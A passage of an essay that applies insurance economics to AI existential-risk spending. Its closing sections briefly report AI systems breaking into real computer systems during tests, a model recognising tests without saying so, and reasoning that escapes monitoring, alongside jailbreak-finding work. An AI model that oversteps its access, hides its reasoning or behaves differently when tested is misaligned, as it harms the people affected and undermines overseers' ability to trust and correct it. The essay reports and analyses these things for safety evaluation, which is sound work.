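The top of the fraction is what the person would lose by dying. The bottom is the well-being the person loses by spending a dollar, multiplied by the chance of being alive. Dividing m by d gives the value of a statistical life. The survey *The Value of a Statistical Life* (Andersson and Treich, 2009) gives the same formula with an extra term at the bottom for people who care about what they leave to others.

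In one illustration, five people die on the roads each year in a city of 100,000. A safety project would cut that to two, and each resident would pay $150 a year for it. The city could collect $15 million to prevent three deaths, so the value of a statistical life is $5 million. This figure is a price for small changes in risk, added up over many people. It does not imply that any resident would accept $5 million to die, or could pay $5 million to avoid certain death.

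The household's utility curve can't supply the figure on its own, because someone must also decide how bad death is compared with poverty. Suppose a person's savings and future earnings come to $2 million, and that living out the rest of life on a total of $13,500 would be no better than dying. Under logarithmic utility, and at a low risk of death, the value of a statistical life is

2,000,000 × ln(2,000,000/13,500) ≈ $10 million.

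Lowering the $13,500 to $1,000 raises the answer to about $15.2 million. Economists therefore estimate the value from what people do, mainly the extra pay workers get for dangerous jobs, and from surveys.

The $10 million usually quoted as the value US agencies place on a statistical life is now somewhat low. The US Department of Transportation uses $14.2 million for analyses with a base year of 2025, up from $9.1 million for 2012. Agencies also don't put a price on health in every decision. *EPA will no longer consider health-related monetary benefits of reducing air pollution* (Feldscher, 2026) reported in January 2026 that the Environmental Protection Agency would stop calculating the economic benefits to health when it sets air pollution limits.

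Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, applies the $10 million to AI. To avoid a 1% chance of death, a person would pay

1% × $10 million = $100,000,

which is more than US income per person of about $85,000 a year. The comparison looks absurd until one remembers that the $85,000 is one year's income and the $100,000 protects all the years a person has left, perhaps 40 or more. Spread over 20 years, the payment comes to $5,000 a year, or about 6% of income. That would be the price of removing the whole risk, and Jones's model reduces it according to how well the spending works. At the Department of Transportation's value, the $100,000 becomes $142,000.

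Multiplying the risk by $10 million is reliable only for small risks. The person with $2 million would pay about $97,500 to remove a 1% risk of death, close to the $100,000 that multiplying gives. To remove a 10% risk, the person would pay about $787,000, not $1 million. To remove a 50% risk, the person would pay about $1.84 million, while multiplying gives $5 million, more than the person will ever have. So someone who thinks AI has a 50% chance of killing everyone can't value removing that risk at half of $10 million per person.

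Analysts also should not double the result just because the household paid about twice its expected loss for insurance. That multiple converted an expected loss into a willingness to pay, and the value of a statistical life already measures willingness to pay.

### Why the reversal at high risk disappears

Risk aversion lowered what the household on the crumbling cliff would pay for prevention, because it would probably lose the house anyway and then miss the money. Crainich, Eeckhoudt and Hammitt (2013) give the same explanation in *The Value of Risk Reduction*. But a person who dies without heirs is no worse off for having spent money beforehand.

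The table compares the household, which has $500,000, with the person who has $2 million. Each has logarithmic utility and pays to cut a risk by one percentage point.

| Chance before and after | Most the household would pay to protect its house | Most the person would pay to protect their life |
|---|---|---|
| 1% to 0% | $7,983 | $97,500 |
| 10% to 9% | $5,835 | $106,900 |
| 25% to 24% | $4,048 | $127,300 |
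| 50% to 49% | $2,687 | $186,800 |
| 90% to 89% | $1,750 | $730,500 |

As the danger grows, the amounts for the house fall and those for the life rise. Pratt and Zeckhauser (1996), in *Willingness to Pay and the Distribution of Risk and Wealth*, named this rise the "dead-anyway" effect. A person who will probably be dead has little reason to save, so someone with a fatal disease may rationally spend almost everything on a small chance of a cure. The person in the table would pay $1.84 million out of $2 million to cut the risk of death from 90% to 80%.

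Pratt and Zeckhauser cite findings by Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman that people playing Russian roulette with a six-chamber gun would place more value on removing the only bullet than on removing one of four. Both cut the risk of death by about 17 percentage points. But the person with $2 million should pay more to remove one of four, about $1.62 million compared with about $1.13 million for the only bullet, because with three bullets still in the gun there is an even chance of dying and having no use for the money.

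Another effect works in the opposite direction. When one person has to buy a large reduction in risk, each payment leaves that person poorer and less willing to make the next. Pratt and Zeckhauser suggest that a community near a toxic waste dump might pay $1 million to prevent a tenth of an expected death, but that a single person facing the whole 10% risk would be unlikely to pay that much. With the figures used here, one person would pay $787,000 to remove a 10% risk, while 1,000 such people facing a 0.01% risk each would pay about $1,000 apiece, or $1 million in all.

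Governments shouldn't always base spending on what people at high risk would pay for protection. A dying patient may be willing to spend without limit because money has lost its value to them, but the taxpayers who fund the treatment expect to live and have other uses for their money. Pratt and Zeckhauser therefore recommend removing this "dead-anyway" effect from willingness to pay when public money is at stake. For an extinction risk that everyone shares equally, the correction should make no difference, because taxpayers face the same chance of dying as the people they protect. It would matter for an AI danger that threatened one town or one hospital's patients.

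When a person has heirs, willingness to pay can still fall as the risk rises, as it does for the house on the cliff. Breyer and Felder consider people whose wealth is largely in future earnings, which disappear when they die, and who can't buy life insurance. A breadwinner's death would leave the family poor, and money spent on failed precautions would make it poorer just when it needed money most. This exception doesn't apply to extinction, which would kill the heirs as well.

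The evidence that real people behave as the table suggests is weak. According to Breyer and Felder, a 1987 questionnaire study by Smith and Desvousges found that in most cases people offered to pay more for a reduction in risk when the starting risk was smaller. A government convinced that AI was very dangerous could justify spending more per percentage point of risk reduction, but it shouldn't expect voters to agree.

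### Paying people in advance for the risk

Nobody could collect a payout after an extinction, but the people at risk could collect one before it. Nate Soares made this idea central to "apocalypse insurance", his scheme, mentioned earlier, for charging AI companies. He is president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which argues for halting the development of superhuman AI.

Soares starts from ordinary liability. A factory owner who poisons the neighbours' air should pay for the damage, and should carry insurance if the damage could exceed what the owner has. Otherwise the owner keeps the gains and leaves the neighbours to bear the losses, which Soares regards as a form of theft. He argues that AI companies are taking this kind of risk with everybody's lives.

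Listeners objected that an insurer would sell such a company cover against destroying the world for almost nothing, because the insurer would never have to pay. Soares agreed that an ordinary policy wouldn't work. Instead, the company would immediately pay every person it puts at risk for permission to impose that risk. More dangerous behaviour would require larger payments, making recklessness unaffordable, and companies could borrow against their future success to pay them. He presented this as the principled answer, not as a working policy. He doubts that the world could organise it, so he favours a worldwide shutdown enforced by governments.

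One commenter tried to work out the bill. Superforecasters, people with unusually good records in forecasting contests, had put the risk of an AI apocalypse before 2100 at 0.38%. The commenter valued the world at 20 times its yearly output and spread the charge over 77 years. With world output at roughly $100 trillion, the sum is

0.38% × 20 × $100 trillion ÷ 77 ≈ $100 billion a year.

The commenter called this a vast underestimate because it ignores the value of human life. Economists once valued lives in a similar way, by what people earned. Andersson and Treich explain that economists largely abandoned this method because it puts no value on retired people and ignores what people would pay to be safe. At $10 million per statistical life, avoiding a 0.38% risk of death is worth $38,000 to each person. For about 340 million Americans over the same 77 years, that is roughly $168 billion a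 year, or about $490 per person each year, not counting the value to people outside the United States.

Several commenters correctly replied that a payment in advance isn't insurance. Under Soares's scheme, everyone would get the money whether or not a catastrophe came, nobody would pool risk, and people who died would have received no more than people who survived. The closest household comparison is the extra pay workers get for dangerous jobs, which is also one of the main sources of estimates for the value of a statistical life.

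The other serious objection is that no payment would be enough at high risk. This concerns the least a person would accept for taking on a risk, which Andersson and Treich expect to be nearly equal to willingness to pay when the risk is small. Under logarithmic utility, the person with $2 million would accept about $38,500 for a 0.38% risk of death, about $1.5 million for a 10% risk, and about $295 million for a 50% risk.

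Those figures depend on the assumption that more money always brings noticeably more well-being. With the stronger dislike of poverty used earlier, where utility is minus one divided by wealth, extra wealth soon adds almost nothing to well-being. If the utility of death is set so that the value of a statistical life is again $10 million, no sum would persuade this person to accept a risk of death above one in six. Cook and Graham allow for such cases by treating the compensation as infinite. They cite the economist Ezra Mishan's observation that a destitute man might accept certain death to save his family from starvation, while someone with nobody to provide for has little reason to accept it.

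The commenter who raised this objection would have accepted a 16% chance of death for $1 million, but said that with $50 million in the bank, no payment would be enough. Since a company would have to satisfy everyone, one rich person could veto the project.

A company might offer longer life in place of money. Jones cites his earlier paper, in which fairly large risks of extinction could be worth taking if AI also lowered the ordinary risk of dying, because extra years don't lose their value as quickly as extra dollars. But a company can promise extra years without spending anything, and would deliver them only if the project succeeds, so the offer has the same weakness as a promise of a larger share of the gains from superintelligence. Soares conceded that his proposal was underspecified on such points. The proposal also needs an agreed probability, or the companies and the public will never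 settle on a price.

### Catastrophes that leave survivors

Most disasters that people fear from AI would leave survivors. An engineered virus might kill one person in a hundred, or an attack on power grids might kill fewer but ruin millions. Survivors could receive payouts, so much more of the household comparison holds. They would have lost houses, savings and breadwinners, and an extra dollar would be worth far more to them than before, so they would have good reason to want cover for lost income and property, though not for grief. Cook and Graham argue on these grounds that courts award more than is efficient when they try to compensate fully for a death.

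The difficulty is finding someone able to pay. Suppose every household starts with $500,000 and a catastrophe takes $400,000 from one in ten. If each household contributed $40,000, they would all end up with $460,000. If the catastrophe took $400,000 from every household, each would have $100,000 left, with no better-off neighbours to draw on. Cook and Graham note that fair insurance requires a large group of insurers whose total wealth is the same whether or not the loss occurs. That condition might roughly hold for a virus that killed one person in a hundred, if the economy kept running. It wouldn't hold if the world economy collapsed, and claims on bankrupt insurers would be worth little even to people who badly needed them.

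Survivors of a permanent collapse might have no banks, insurers or courts. Dollars would be useless to them, but stores of food, seed and tools could do what a payout does for a household after a fire.

Much less of the comparison with household insurance holds for extinction. It can still be rational to pay a yearly sum against something unlikely, and for small risks the sum should still rise in proportion to the risk removed. But there is no payout or pooling of risk, and the household's $804 is no guide to how much to spend. That amount depends on the value people place on their own lives, a measure that leaves out everyone not yet born and any way in which the end of humanity is worse than the sum of the individual deaths.

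## Setting a probability without a claims record

A fair premium depends on the probability of a loss and its size, and for AI the probability is harder to find. A fire insurer can estimate that probability from past claims, even though it can't predict which houses will burn. At the usual rate of 0.24 fire and lightning claims a year per 100 houses, an insurer that watched 100,000 houses for a year would expect about 240 claims. The actual count would usually be within 30 of that, which is enough to estimate the rate to within about an eighth. An insurer that watched only 1,000 houses might see anywhere from zero to five claims, and would learn very little about the rate.

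Nobody can estimate the chance of human extinction by counting past cases, because there is only one humanity and nobody would be left to record its loss. The years without an AI catastrophe are also weak evidence. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, about four years ago. If the yearly chance of a catastrophe had been 53%, the world would still have had a one-in-20 chance of getting through four years unharmed, so a statistician with only that record could not confidently rule out 53% or any lower figure. Today's systems are also much more capable than those of 2022, so the early years are a poor guide to the next one.

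### Whether humanity needs a pool

Some critics reject the household comparison because humanity has nobody to pool its risk with. In one online argument, a defender of spending on existential risk asked whether a healthy 30-year-old, with less than a 0.1% chance of dying, would be irrational to buy cheap life insurance for their family. The critic answered that the insurer isn't gambling, because it can predict its claims almost exactly across millions of policies, whereas humanity gambles once and has no portfolio to average out the 99.9% chance that the money achieves nothing. The defender replied that the question was about the buyer, who also gambles only once.

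The defender is right that the number of other customers doesn't affect what the buyer would pay. The $804 that the household would pay for fire insurance depends on its wealth, its dislike of risk, the size of the loss and the chance of fire. The pool matters to the seller, who could not otherwise promise $400,000 in return for a few hundred dollars.

A household alone on an island could not buy fire insurance, but it would still have good reason to buy a smoke alarm. Fires killed 3,920 people in the United States in 2024, about one person in 87,000. If an alarm halved that risk, then at $10 million per statistical life it would be worth about $58 a year to each person in the house, whether or not anyone else owned one. AI safety work is also prevention. Without a pool to share the risk there can be no payout, which would be useless after an extinction anyway, but the reason for prevention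 remains.

The critic's stronger objection was that risk aversion about money makes insurance worth more than the expected loss, but lives don't work like money, since the thousandth life saved matters as much as the first. This is a fair objection to applying the household's multiple of two to a count of lives. But the critic was wrong to conclude from it that saving one person for certain is better than a 0.1% chance of doing something much larger. If every life counts equally, a one-in-a-thousand chance of saving a million people is worth as much as saving a thousand for certain. Someone who still prefers the certain rescue must either value each additional life less or refuse to average over chances, which would also rule out buying most smoke alarms.

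Funding many safety projects spreads the risk that any one of them fails, but it does not create an insurance pool. If the danger turns out not to exist, all of the projects will have been unnecessary.

An insurance pool also provides a claims record, which humanity lacks. The insurer uses past fire claims from the houses it covers to set their premiums.

### Whether a guess can guide policy

Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, argue that a forecaster can justify a probability to a sceptic in only a few ways, and that none of them works for existential risk from AI.

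One way to set a probability is to count similar past cases, which statisticians call a reference class. A car insurer looks at drivers in the same city, perhaps of the same age and with the same kind of car. Its estimate might shift by 20% depending on the data it chose, which is good enough for selling policies. For AI, people have proposed the extinction of animal species, the industrial revolution and accidents that caused mass deaths as reference classes. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that none of these shows whether superintelligent AI is possible or whether people would lose control of it.

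Another way to set a probability is to calculate it from a theory. Astronomers have never seen an asteroid cause a global catastrophe, but they have observed thousands of small impacts. They can model how frequency falls as size rises and extend that curve to large impacts. AI risk depends on technical progress and on what governments and companies do, and nobody has a comparable curve for those.

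That leaves personal judgement, which people might trust if the forecaster had a good record on other questions. Narayanan and Kapoor show why such a record is little help with rare events. They imagine two forecasters answering different sets of questions. One always gives the true probability. The other does the same but never goes below 1%, and so reports a one-in-a-million danger as one in a hundred. Under a standard scoring rule, each would have to make roughly 100 million forecasts for the better one to have a 95% chance of scoring higher. If both answered the same questions, the number would fall to about 100,000, which is still more than anyone answers.

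They also suspect the estimates run high. People who believe AI will change the world are more likely to work on it, and people who worry about extinction are more likely to take up forecasting it. The scoring rule gives an infinite penalty to anyone who assigns zero probability to an event that then happens, so a forecaster who is unsure has a reason to round up.

Estimates of the risk vary widely. In a tournament that the Forecasting Research Institute ran in late 2022, the median AI expert put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 3%, while the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%. A quarter of the experts said 12% or more and a quarter said 0.25% or less. Spread evenly to 2100, the two medians come to about 0.04% and 0.005% a year, both below the 0.1% risk to the household's home. Some prominent people have since given much higher figures. In late 2024 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer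 of the field, put the chance of extinction at 10% to 20% within 30 years. In 2025 Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, gave a 25% chance of things going very badly, a broader category than extinction. *Silicon Valley Escalates Warnings About Existential Risks of AI* (Ghaffary, 2026) reports that the warnings have grown louder since then, but that does not by itself make the evidence for them stronger.

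### Replies to the sceptics

Without a claims record, an estimate of one in a million is as hard to justify as an estimate of 10%. A government that spends nothing on AI safety is still making a judgement about the probability, because any budget, including zero, makes sense only for some range of probabilities.

People can also foresee a kind of disaster that has never happened, as the Center for AI Policy's *Finding the Evidence for Evidence-Based AI Regulations* (2024) points out. NASA had never lost a Space Shuttle when Roger Boisjoly, an engineer at the company that made the booster rockets, warned his managers that the seals could fail and kill the crew. Price recounts how Boisjoly and four colleagues argued for hours on the eve of the *Challenger* launch that the cold made it too dangerous. They had no claims record for shuttles, but they did have data on the seals. The example gives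 only limited support to AI forecasting, because AI researchers don't have an agreed mechanism of failure that they can test.

Judgement has also worked well for some events without a close precedent. In mid-December 2021, users of the forecasting site Metaculus put the chance that Russia would invade Ukraine before 2023 at 34%. By February 11 they had raised it to 70%, while some commentators still insisted it wouldn't happen, and Russia invaded 13 days later. But the forecasters had troop movements to watch and many earlier invasions for comparison, and they soon found out whether they were right. People forecasting extinction by 2100 have none of these advantages.

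Price's rule is that the worse an outcome is, the less probable it must be before anyone can ignore it, so there is no need for a precise figure. He supports the rule with a contrast from the philosopher Heather Douglas, in which who has to prove what depends on how harmful a mistake would be. Emergency rooms treat many people who turn out not to be having a heart attack, because missing one is so harmful, while criminal courts let some guilty people go, because convicting an innocent person is so harmful.

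Much of the disagreement is about which of these institutions AI policy should resemble. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a state should not limit people's freedom because of beliefs that reasonable people can reject, and they give a ban on openly releasing AI models as an example. Their principle is close to the court's standard, and it is a sound reason to demand good evidence before banning anything. Paying researchers to test AI systems restricts people only through their taxes, so the emergency room's standard fits it better. Narayanan and Kapoor also favour policies that would do some good even if the risk were negligible. Better computer security at AI companies would probably pass that test, but spending Jones's $310 billion a year would not.

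Price's rule also can't rank dangers. Nobody can prove that the chance of an alien invasion is below one in 10 million, yet governments reasonably spend almost nothing on it. Anyone dividing a budget among several dangers still has to judge which are more likely.

### How insurers manage with little or no record

Insurers have sold cover against hurricanes, reactor accidents and terrorism despite having few past losses to count. Each case shows what they used instead of a claims record and how much of the risk they left others to bear.

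A stretch of coast may have had only two severe hurricanes in a century, too few to set a price. Since the 1980s insurers have used catastrophe models, which supplement the limited loss data with scientific research, according to the NAIC, the association of US state insurance regulators. A typical model simulates thousands of years of storms, works out the wind at each insured house, estimates the damage for that type of building and adds up the claims. Dividing the total by the number of simulated years gives the average yearly loss. Modellers have few severe hurricanes to study, but they can rely on many measurements of wind and roof damage. Small AI accidents happen too, but nobody has worked out how their frequency relates to the frequency of large ones.

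Nuclear power is a closer match, because it had no record at the start. In 1957 Brookhaven National Laboratory estimated for the US government that the worst accident at a large reactor might kill 3,400 people and do $7 billion of damage. Some of the experts it consulted refused to estimate the probability, saying a figure would be meaningless. Others gave estimates from one in 100,000 to one in a billion per reactor each year. Insurers responded by forming pools, which shared the risk of each reactor among many companies and together offered $60 million of cover, less than 1% of the worst estimate. Congress promised up to $500 million more from the government and capped the industry's liability at the total. The insurers also planned to refund part of the premiums after about ten years if claims stayed low, which made sense when they didn't know the right price.

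The world's reactors have since run for roughly 20,000 reactor-years, with two accidents that did serious harm to the public, at Chernobyl and Fukushima. That is about one per 10,000 reactor-years, ten times the highest of the 1957 estimates. The comparison is rough, since the experts had American designs in mind and Chernobyl's reactor lacked a containment building. Still, it suggests that experts without an accident record don't always exaggerate the risk.

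Terrorism insurance changed after a single enormous loss. Before September 11, 2001, most commercial policies covered terrorism without charging separately for it. The attacks cost insurers about $59 billion in 2024 dollars, and insurers began to exclude terrorism from their policies. In 2002 Congress passed the Terrorism Risk Insurance Act, which requires insurers to offer the cover and promises federal help with very large losses. The U.S. Treasury's *Report on the Effectiveness of the Terrorism Risk Insurance Program* (2026) estimates that insurers earned about $64.1 billion in terrorism premiums between 2003 and 2025, not counting insurers that companies set up to cover themselves. That averages $2.8 billion a year, enough to pay for a loss the size of September 11 about once every 21 years, before any costs.

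Insurers can sell terrorism cover partly because the government takes on much of the risk of large losses. Once an insurer's losses pass its deductible and the industry's pass $200 million, the government pays 80% of the rest, and by law neither pays for losses above $100 billion in a year. Modelled losses from nuclear, biological and chemical attacks run as high as $625 billion. Insurers therefore never had to price the extreme cases, which matter most in the argument about AI. *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big* (Sellers, 2026) reports that Anthropic has told investors a catastrophic AI incident could exceed what insurers can cover.

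### The terrorism exercise, and a proposal to copy it

Every year the Treasury also makes insurers calculate what an imaginary attack would cost them, as part of a data call. In the U.S. Treasury's *Terrorism Risk Insurance Program 2026 Data Call* (2026), terrorists hijack a loaded cargo jet and blow it up over Ashburn, Virginia, wrecking buildings within 500 metres, including 11 data centres. At the same moment, malware disables a large cloud provider, which takes a week to recover fully. The Treasury specifies the damage in each ring around the explosion and the share of workers killed. Each insurer then uses its own policies to calculate its total losses and how they would be split among itself, its customers, its reinsurers and the government. The Treasury estimates that the whole form takes about 90 hours to complete.

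The estimates for Ashburn added up to about $14.6 billion, nearly nine-tenths of it from the cloud outage rather than the explosion. A scenario set in Newark the year before came to about $1.5 billion. Few people would have guessed the size of that difference, or its cause, without the calculations.

Carpenter, Douplitzky-Lunati and Purohit (2026), in *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster*, propose that the US government run the same exercise for AI catastrophes. They argue that war games about AI already exist, but nobody follows them with systematic estimates of the losses, which insurers have the staff, computers and experience to make. The terrorism program costs only $4 million to $7 million a year. Carpenter et al. expect the exercise to calm exaggerated fears, because underwriting gives less weight to the least plausible disasters. One objection is that an AI disaster might be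 global and set off further disasters. They reply that a bioweapon or a cyberattack does kinds of damage that insurers already know how to estimate, whether or not AI was involved.

The proposal looks cheap and useful for catastrophes that leave survivors, but it would do little for the argument about extinction. Analysts can already value that loss from what people would pay to stay alive, but they lack a probability. The proposal wouldn't supply one, because the Treasury specifies the event and never asks insurers how likely it is.

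*Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025), an earlier paper from some of the same Harvard group, tries to fill that gap. It proposes that one team write detailed scenarios and a separate team of underwriters give each a probability and a cost. Suppose the underwriters expected one scenario to happen once in 200 years and cost $100 billion, and another to happen once in 5,000 years and cost $2 trillion. The expected losses would be $500 million and $400 million a year, or $900 million in total, whereas an analyst who counted only past events would put the total at zero.

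The paper concedes that the method cannot remove "deep ambiguity". Disasters that nobody has imagined still add nothing to the estimated probability. The underwriters' probabilities are still judgements, though made by people with practice. Each detail added to a story makes it less probable, but a vivid story often feels more probable. Keeping the writers separate from the underwriters, as the paper recommends, should help with that.

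### Whether ignorance should raise the sum

In the early 1990s, Howard Kunreuther, Robin Hogarth and their colleagues tested how insurers set prices when the odds are uncertain. They mailed a questionnaire to 896 underwriters at 190 American insurance companies, and about a fifth replied. The underwriters priced cover against a $1 million loss with a 1% chance of happening. In the clearest version, experts agreed on both figures, while in the vaguest they disagreed widely about the chance and were unsure about the size of the loss. The underwriters' prices were roughly 1.4 to 1.8 times as high for the vaguest version as for the clearest, whether the danger was an earthquake, a leaking underground tank or an unnamed hazard.

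In earlier experiments, Hogarth and Kunreuther had asked people, including professional actuaries, to price insurance as both buyers and sellers. When the loss was unlikely, both sides put a higher price on cover if the odds were vague, and the sellers added more than the buyers did. The effect shrank as the loss became more likely, and at high probabilities buyers were willing to pay less for cover when the odds were vague.

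The underwriters charged extra when they didn't know the probability, but their reason for doing so doesn't apply to society when it sets a budget for AI safety. With a known 0.1% risk, an insurer of 100,000 households can count on roughly 100 claims. If the risk is equally likely to be 0.05% or 0.15%, the insurer should expect either about 50 claims or about 150, and signing up more customers won't help, because they all share the same unknown rate. It might have to pay out $600 per household after collecting $400, so it needs a larger reserve or a higher price.

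The household, however, should pay up to $804 in both cases under logarithmic utility, because its own chance of a fire averages 0.1% in each. The uncertainty could even end the sale. If the insurer multiplied its price by the underwriters' 1.4 to 1.8 and kept the same share for costs as in 2024, it would charge about $860 to $1,100, and the household would refuse. A society that pays for prevention is like the household, with no seller adding a margin, so it can't justify a bigger safety budget by pointing to what underwriters charge.

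Uncertainty about the probability can raise the amount worth spending, because expected loss depends on the average of the possible probabilities. Suppose someone thinks the chance of an AI catastrophe this century is equally likely to be 0.01%, 0.1%, 1% or 10%. The midpoint of that range on a logarithmic scale is about 0.3%, but the average is about 2.8%. This person should therefore base their spending on a probability about nine times their middle guess.

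Nearly all of that 2.8% comes from the 10% estimate, so the average depends mostly on how seriously to take the most worried forecasters. If the suspicion that estimates run high persuaded the same person to give the 10% figure a one-in-20 chance of being right, and to split the remaining probability equally among the other three, the average would fall to about 0.85%. Accepting the sceptics' argument in this example would cut the budget by more than two-thirds but leave it well above zero.

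An insurer asked to cover an unusual building would send a surveyor before quoting a price. *High-stakes uncertainty warrants caution and research* applies similar reasoning to AI, arguing that even a 1% chance of building, within a decade, something humanity might not survive justifies urgent investigation. Research that could show whether the right figure is nearer 10% or 0.01% is worth paying for early, because the expected loss is a thousand times larger at 10%. For the same reason, a government that starts with a large budget should set a date for reviewing it, as the nuclear insurers did with their refunds.

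## Judging whether safety spending lowers the risk

If the household's home burns down, its policy pays $400,000. A government that funds AI safety work has no such guarantee, because the research may fail or finish too late to help. The closest insurance equivalent would be a policy that sometimes doesn't pay out after a loss, and researchers have asked people how much they would pay for one.

### Insurance that may not pay

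In 1979, Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky introduced probabilistic insurance, a policy that pays after a fire only with some stated probability. In their version, the company refunds the premium whenever it doesn't pay the claim. A risk-averse household should like those terms, because the refund arrives when it is poorest. Under logarithmic utility, the household that would pay $804 for ordinary cover would pay about 36 cents more than half of that for a policy with an even chance of paying. Yet most people found such policies unattractive.

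A refund is unlikely if the insurer has gone bankrupt or found an exclusion in the contract, so Wakker, Thaler and Tversky (1997), in *Probabilistic Insurance*, studied a version without a refund. They asked 86 Stanford students to imagine owning a $125,000 house with a one-in-200 chance of fire each year, and to state the most they would pay to insure it. The students then priced an identical policy, except that after a fire the company would draw a two-digit number and refuse the claim if it matched the last two digits of the customer's social security number. The table gives the median answers from this survey and from two others, in which the researchers stated the price of ordinary cover and asked how much less people would pay for a policy that might not pay out.

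| Who answered | What they insured | Ordinary cover | Cover with a 1% chance of not paying | Cut |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 86 students | $125,000 house | $700 | $500 | 29% |
| The same students | $250,000 house | $1,300 | $900 | 31% |
| 144 students | Car | $100 | $70 | 30% |
| 75 money managers | International investment | $1,000 | $750 | 25% |

Expected utility theory, the method behind the household's $804, predicts that buyers would pay about 1% less for the flawed policy. The household would pay $796, and a student with logarithmic utility who offered $700 for ordinary cover should offer $693. Wakker and colleagues tried 20 utility curves, some representing an extreme aversion to large losses, and the biggest cut was 1.4%. The flaw adds only a one-in-20,000 chance of an uninsured fire, which is too small for risk aversion to matter much. The typical student, who offered $500 for the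 flawed policy, would have refused it even at its fair premium of about $619.

The researchers attribute this to people giving small probabilities too much weight, so that a one-in-20,000 chance seems much more than a hundredth as likely as a one-in-200 chance. A standard formula for this tendency predicts a cut of 23% for the $125,000 house. People also seem to object to the uncertainty more than to the smaller average payout. In a survey of 57 business students in Chicago, the median student would pay 95% of the ordinary price for a policy certain to cover 99% of any claim, but only 50% for one with a 99% chance of covering the whole claim.

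These were hypothetical questions, and people may answer differently when they have to pay. *An Incentive-Compatible Experiment on Probabilistic Insurance* (2020) tested 181 participants with real money, and the amount they were willing to pay still fell sharply as the risk that a claim would go unpaid rose.

### What this means for public support

These results apply directly to prevention. A policy that fails half the time and gives no refund is worth $401 to the household, the same as wiring that halves the chance of a fire, because in both cases the household pays beforehand and keeps half its original chance of an uninsured loss. Wakker and colleagues make the same point about burglar alarms, medical check-ups and new tyres, which reduce a danger without removing it.

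If advocates admit that safety research may fail, support for it will probably fall by more than the admission justifies. When a remedy has a 50% chance of failing, people should offer about half of what they would pay for a sure one, but the formula that accounts for the students' answers predicts they would offer only about 22%. That figure is an extrapolation, because the surveys covered only a 1% chance of failure, but people would probably still offer less than half. Low willingness to pay in an opinion poll is therefore poor evidence that safety work is bad value.

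Advocates of AI safety spending have a reason to call it "insurance" without mentioning the doubt about whether it lowers the risk. Insurance advertising rarely mentions that claims can fail, and customers tend to treat their cover as certain. Anyone who bases AI safety spending on what families pay for house insurance is therefore using the price of cover that buyers consider nearly certain.

Wakker and colleagues conclude from the surveys that people buy insurance mainly because they overweight small probabilities, and less because money matters more to a poorer person. If so, this is another reason, besides lenders' rules, to doubt that widespread home insurance is evidence of prudence. The $804 calculation is unaffected, because it assumes correct probabilities throughout.

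### What to ask of a safety budget

A homeowner can look up an insurer's credit rating, but someone judging a safety budget has to ask which risk the work addresses, what evidence there is that it reduces that risk, and what result would show that it had failed. A proposal "to make AI safe" that doesn't specify what would count as failure can be funded indefinitely, because the absence of a catastrophe will look like success.

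One goal in Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* nearly meets this standard. It concerns the risk that someone might use a model to help make a chemical or biological weapon. Anthropic screens for such requests with separate programs called classifiers, and it pays outsiders who find jailbreaks, which are ways around the safeguards. In February 2026 it committed to building, by January 1, 2027, an internal method that finds jailbreaks at least as well as all those outsiders together. It also promised a report comparing the two sets of findings. If the outsiders had found more, the project would have failed.

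Anthropic completed the goal on October 6, after comparing its automated system with the bounties it ran from April 20 to September 11. But the company judged its own work, and it compared the system with paid volunteers, while the goal mentions state-sponsored attackers as the eventual concern. Finding a weakness also lowers the risk only if someone then fixes it. The result is good evidence that the company can now search for weaknesses faster, but much weaker evidence that an attack is now less likely.

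Nobody can run this kind of test on extinction, so the best available substitute is to plant a known fault in a system and check whether the safety method detects it, as a fire department might test a smoke alarm with a match.

### How far current methods can be relied on

Companies often monitor a model by reading its answers and the reasoning it writes before answering. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, warns that this may catch fewer problems as models improve, because they do more of their reasoning without writing it down. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than its predecessors at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI reported that the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol.

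Interpretability, the study of what happens inside a neural network, is the obvious alternative. Anthropic's interpretability team had mainly aimed to fully understand how these networks work, but Lindsey explains that over the past year it has moved toward research likely to help safety work immediately or within 6 to 18 months. The team already uses its tools for monitoring, but considers them too unreliable to be the main safeguard. Google DeepMind's team had made a similar change a year earlier. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, published by Nanda, Engels and colleagues in December 2025, describes giving up ambitious reverse-engineering to work on problems where they could measure progress. A funder who had paid for full understanding would have reason to be disappointed, but should want teams to change course when they see better uses for their effort, as both teams did.

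The newer tools have produced some results. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one copy of a model to describe its internal activity in words and another to reconstruct the activity from the description (*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*). Before Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6, the descriptions showed that the model had sometimes registered that it was in a test without mentioning it. This matters because good behaviour in a test the model has recognised is weak evidence about its behaviour elsewhere.

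Researchers also tried the planted-fault approach by having AI agents investigate a deliberately misaligned model. Agents with the new tool did better than agents with other methods, though real faults may be harder to find than planted ones. The tool's training also rewards accurate reconstruction of the activity but doesn't directly require the descriptions to be true.

*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) examines "unlearning", which trains a model to forget dangerous knowledge, in this case about cyberattacks. Most of the methods tested appear to hide the knowledge rather than remove it. A funder who checked only whether the model still answered dangerous questions would have counted these methods as successes.

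A fault can persist after a developer has correctly identified it. In the summer of 2026, Claude models broke into real computer systems during cybersecurity tests that Anthropic had deliberately run without the models' usual cyber safeguards. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes the break-ins to the company's operational security and to two flaws in the models: motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. Anthropic had described both flaws in earlier safety documents.

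### What a model of safety spending has to assume

These studies test particular methods on particular faults. They don't show how much a given amount of spending lowers the chance of catastrophe, so anyone who wants that number has to assume it, as Jones does in his model of optimal spending.

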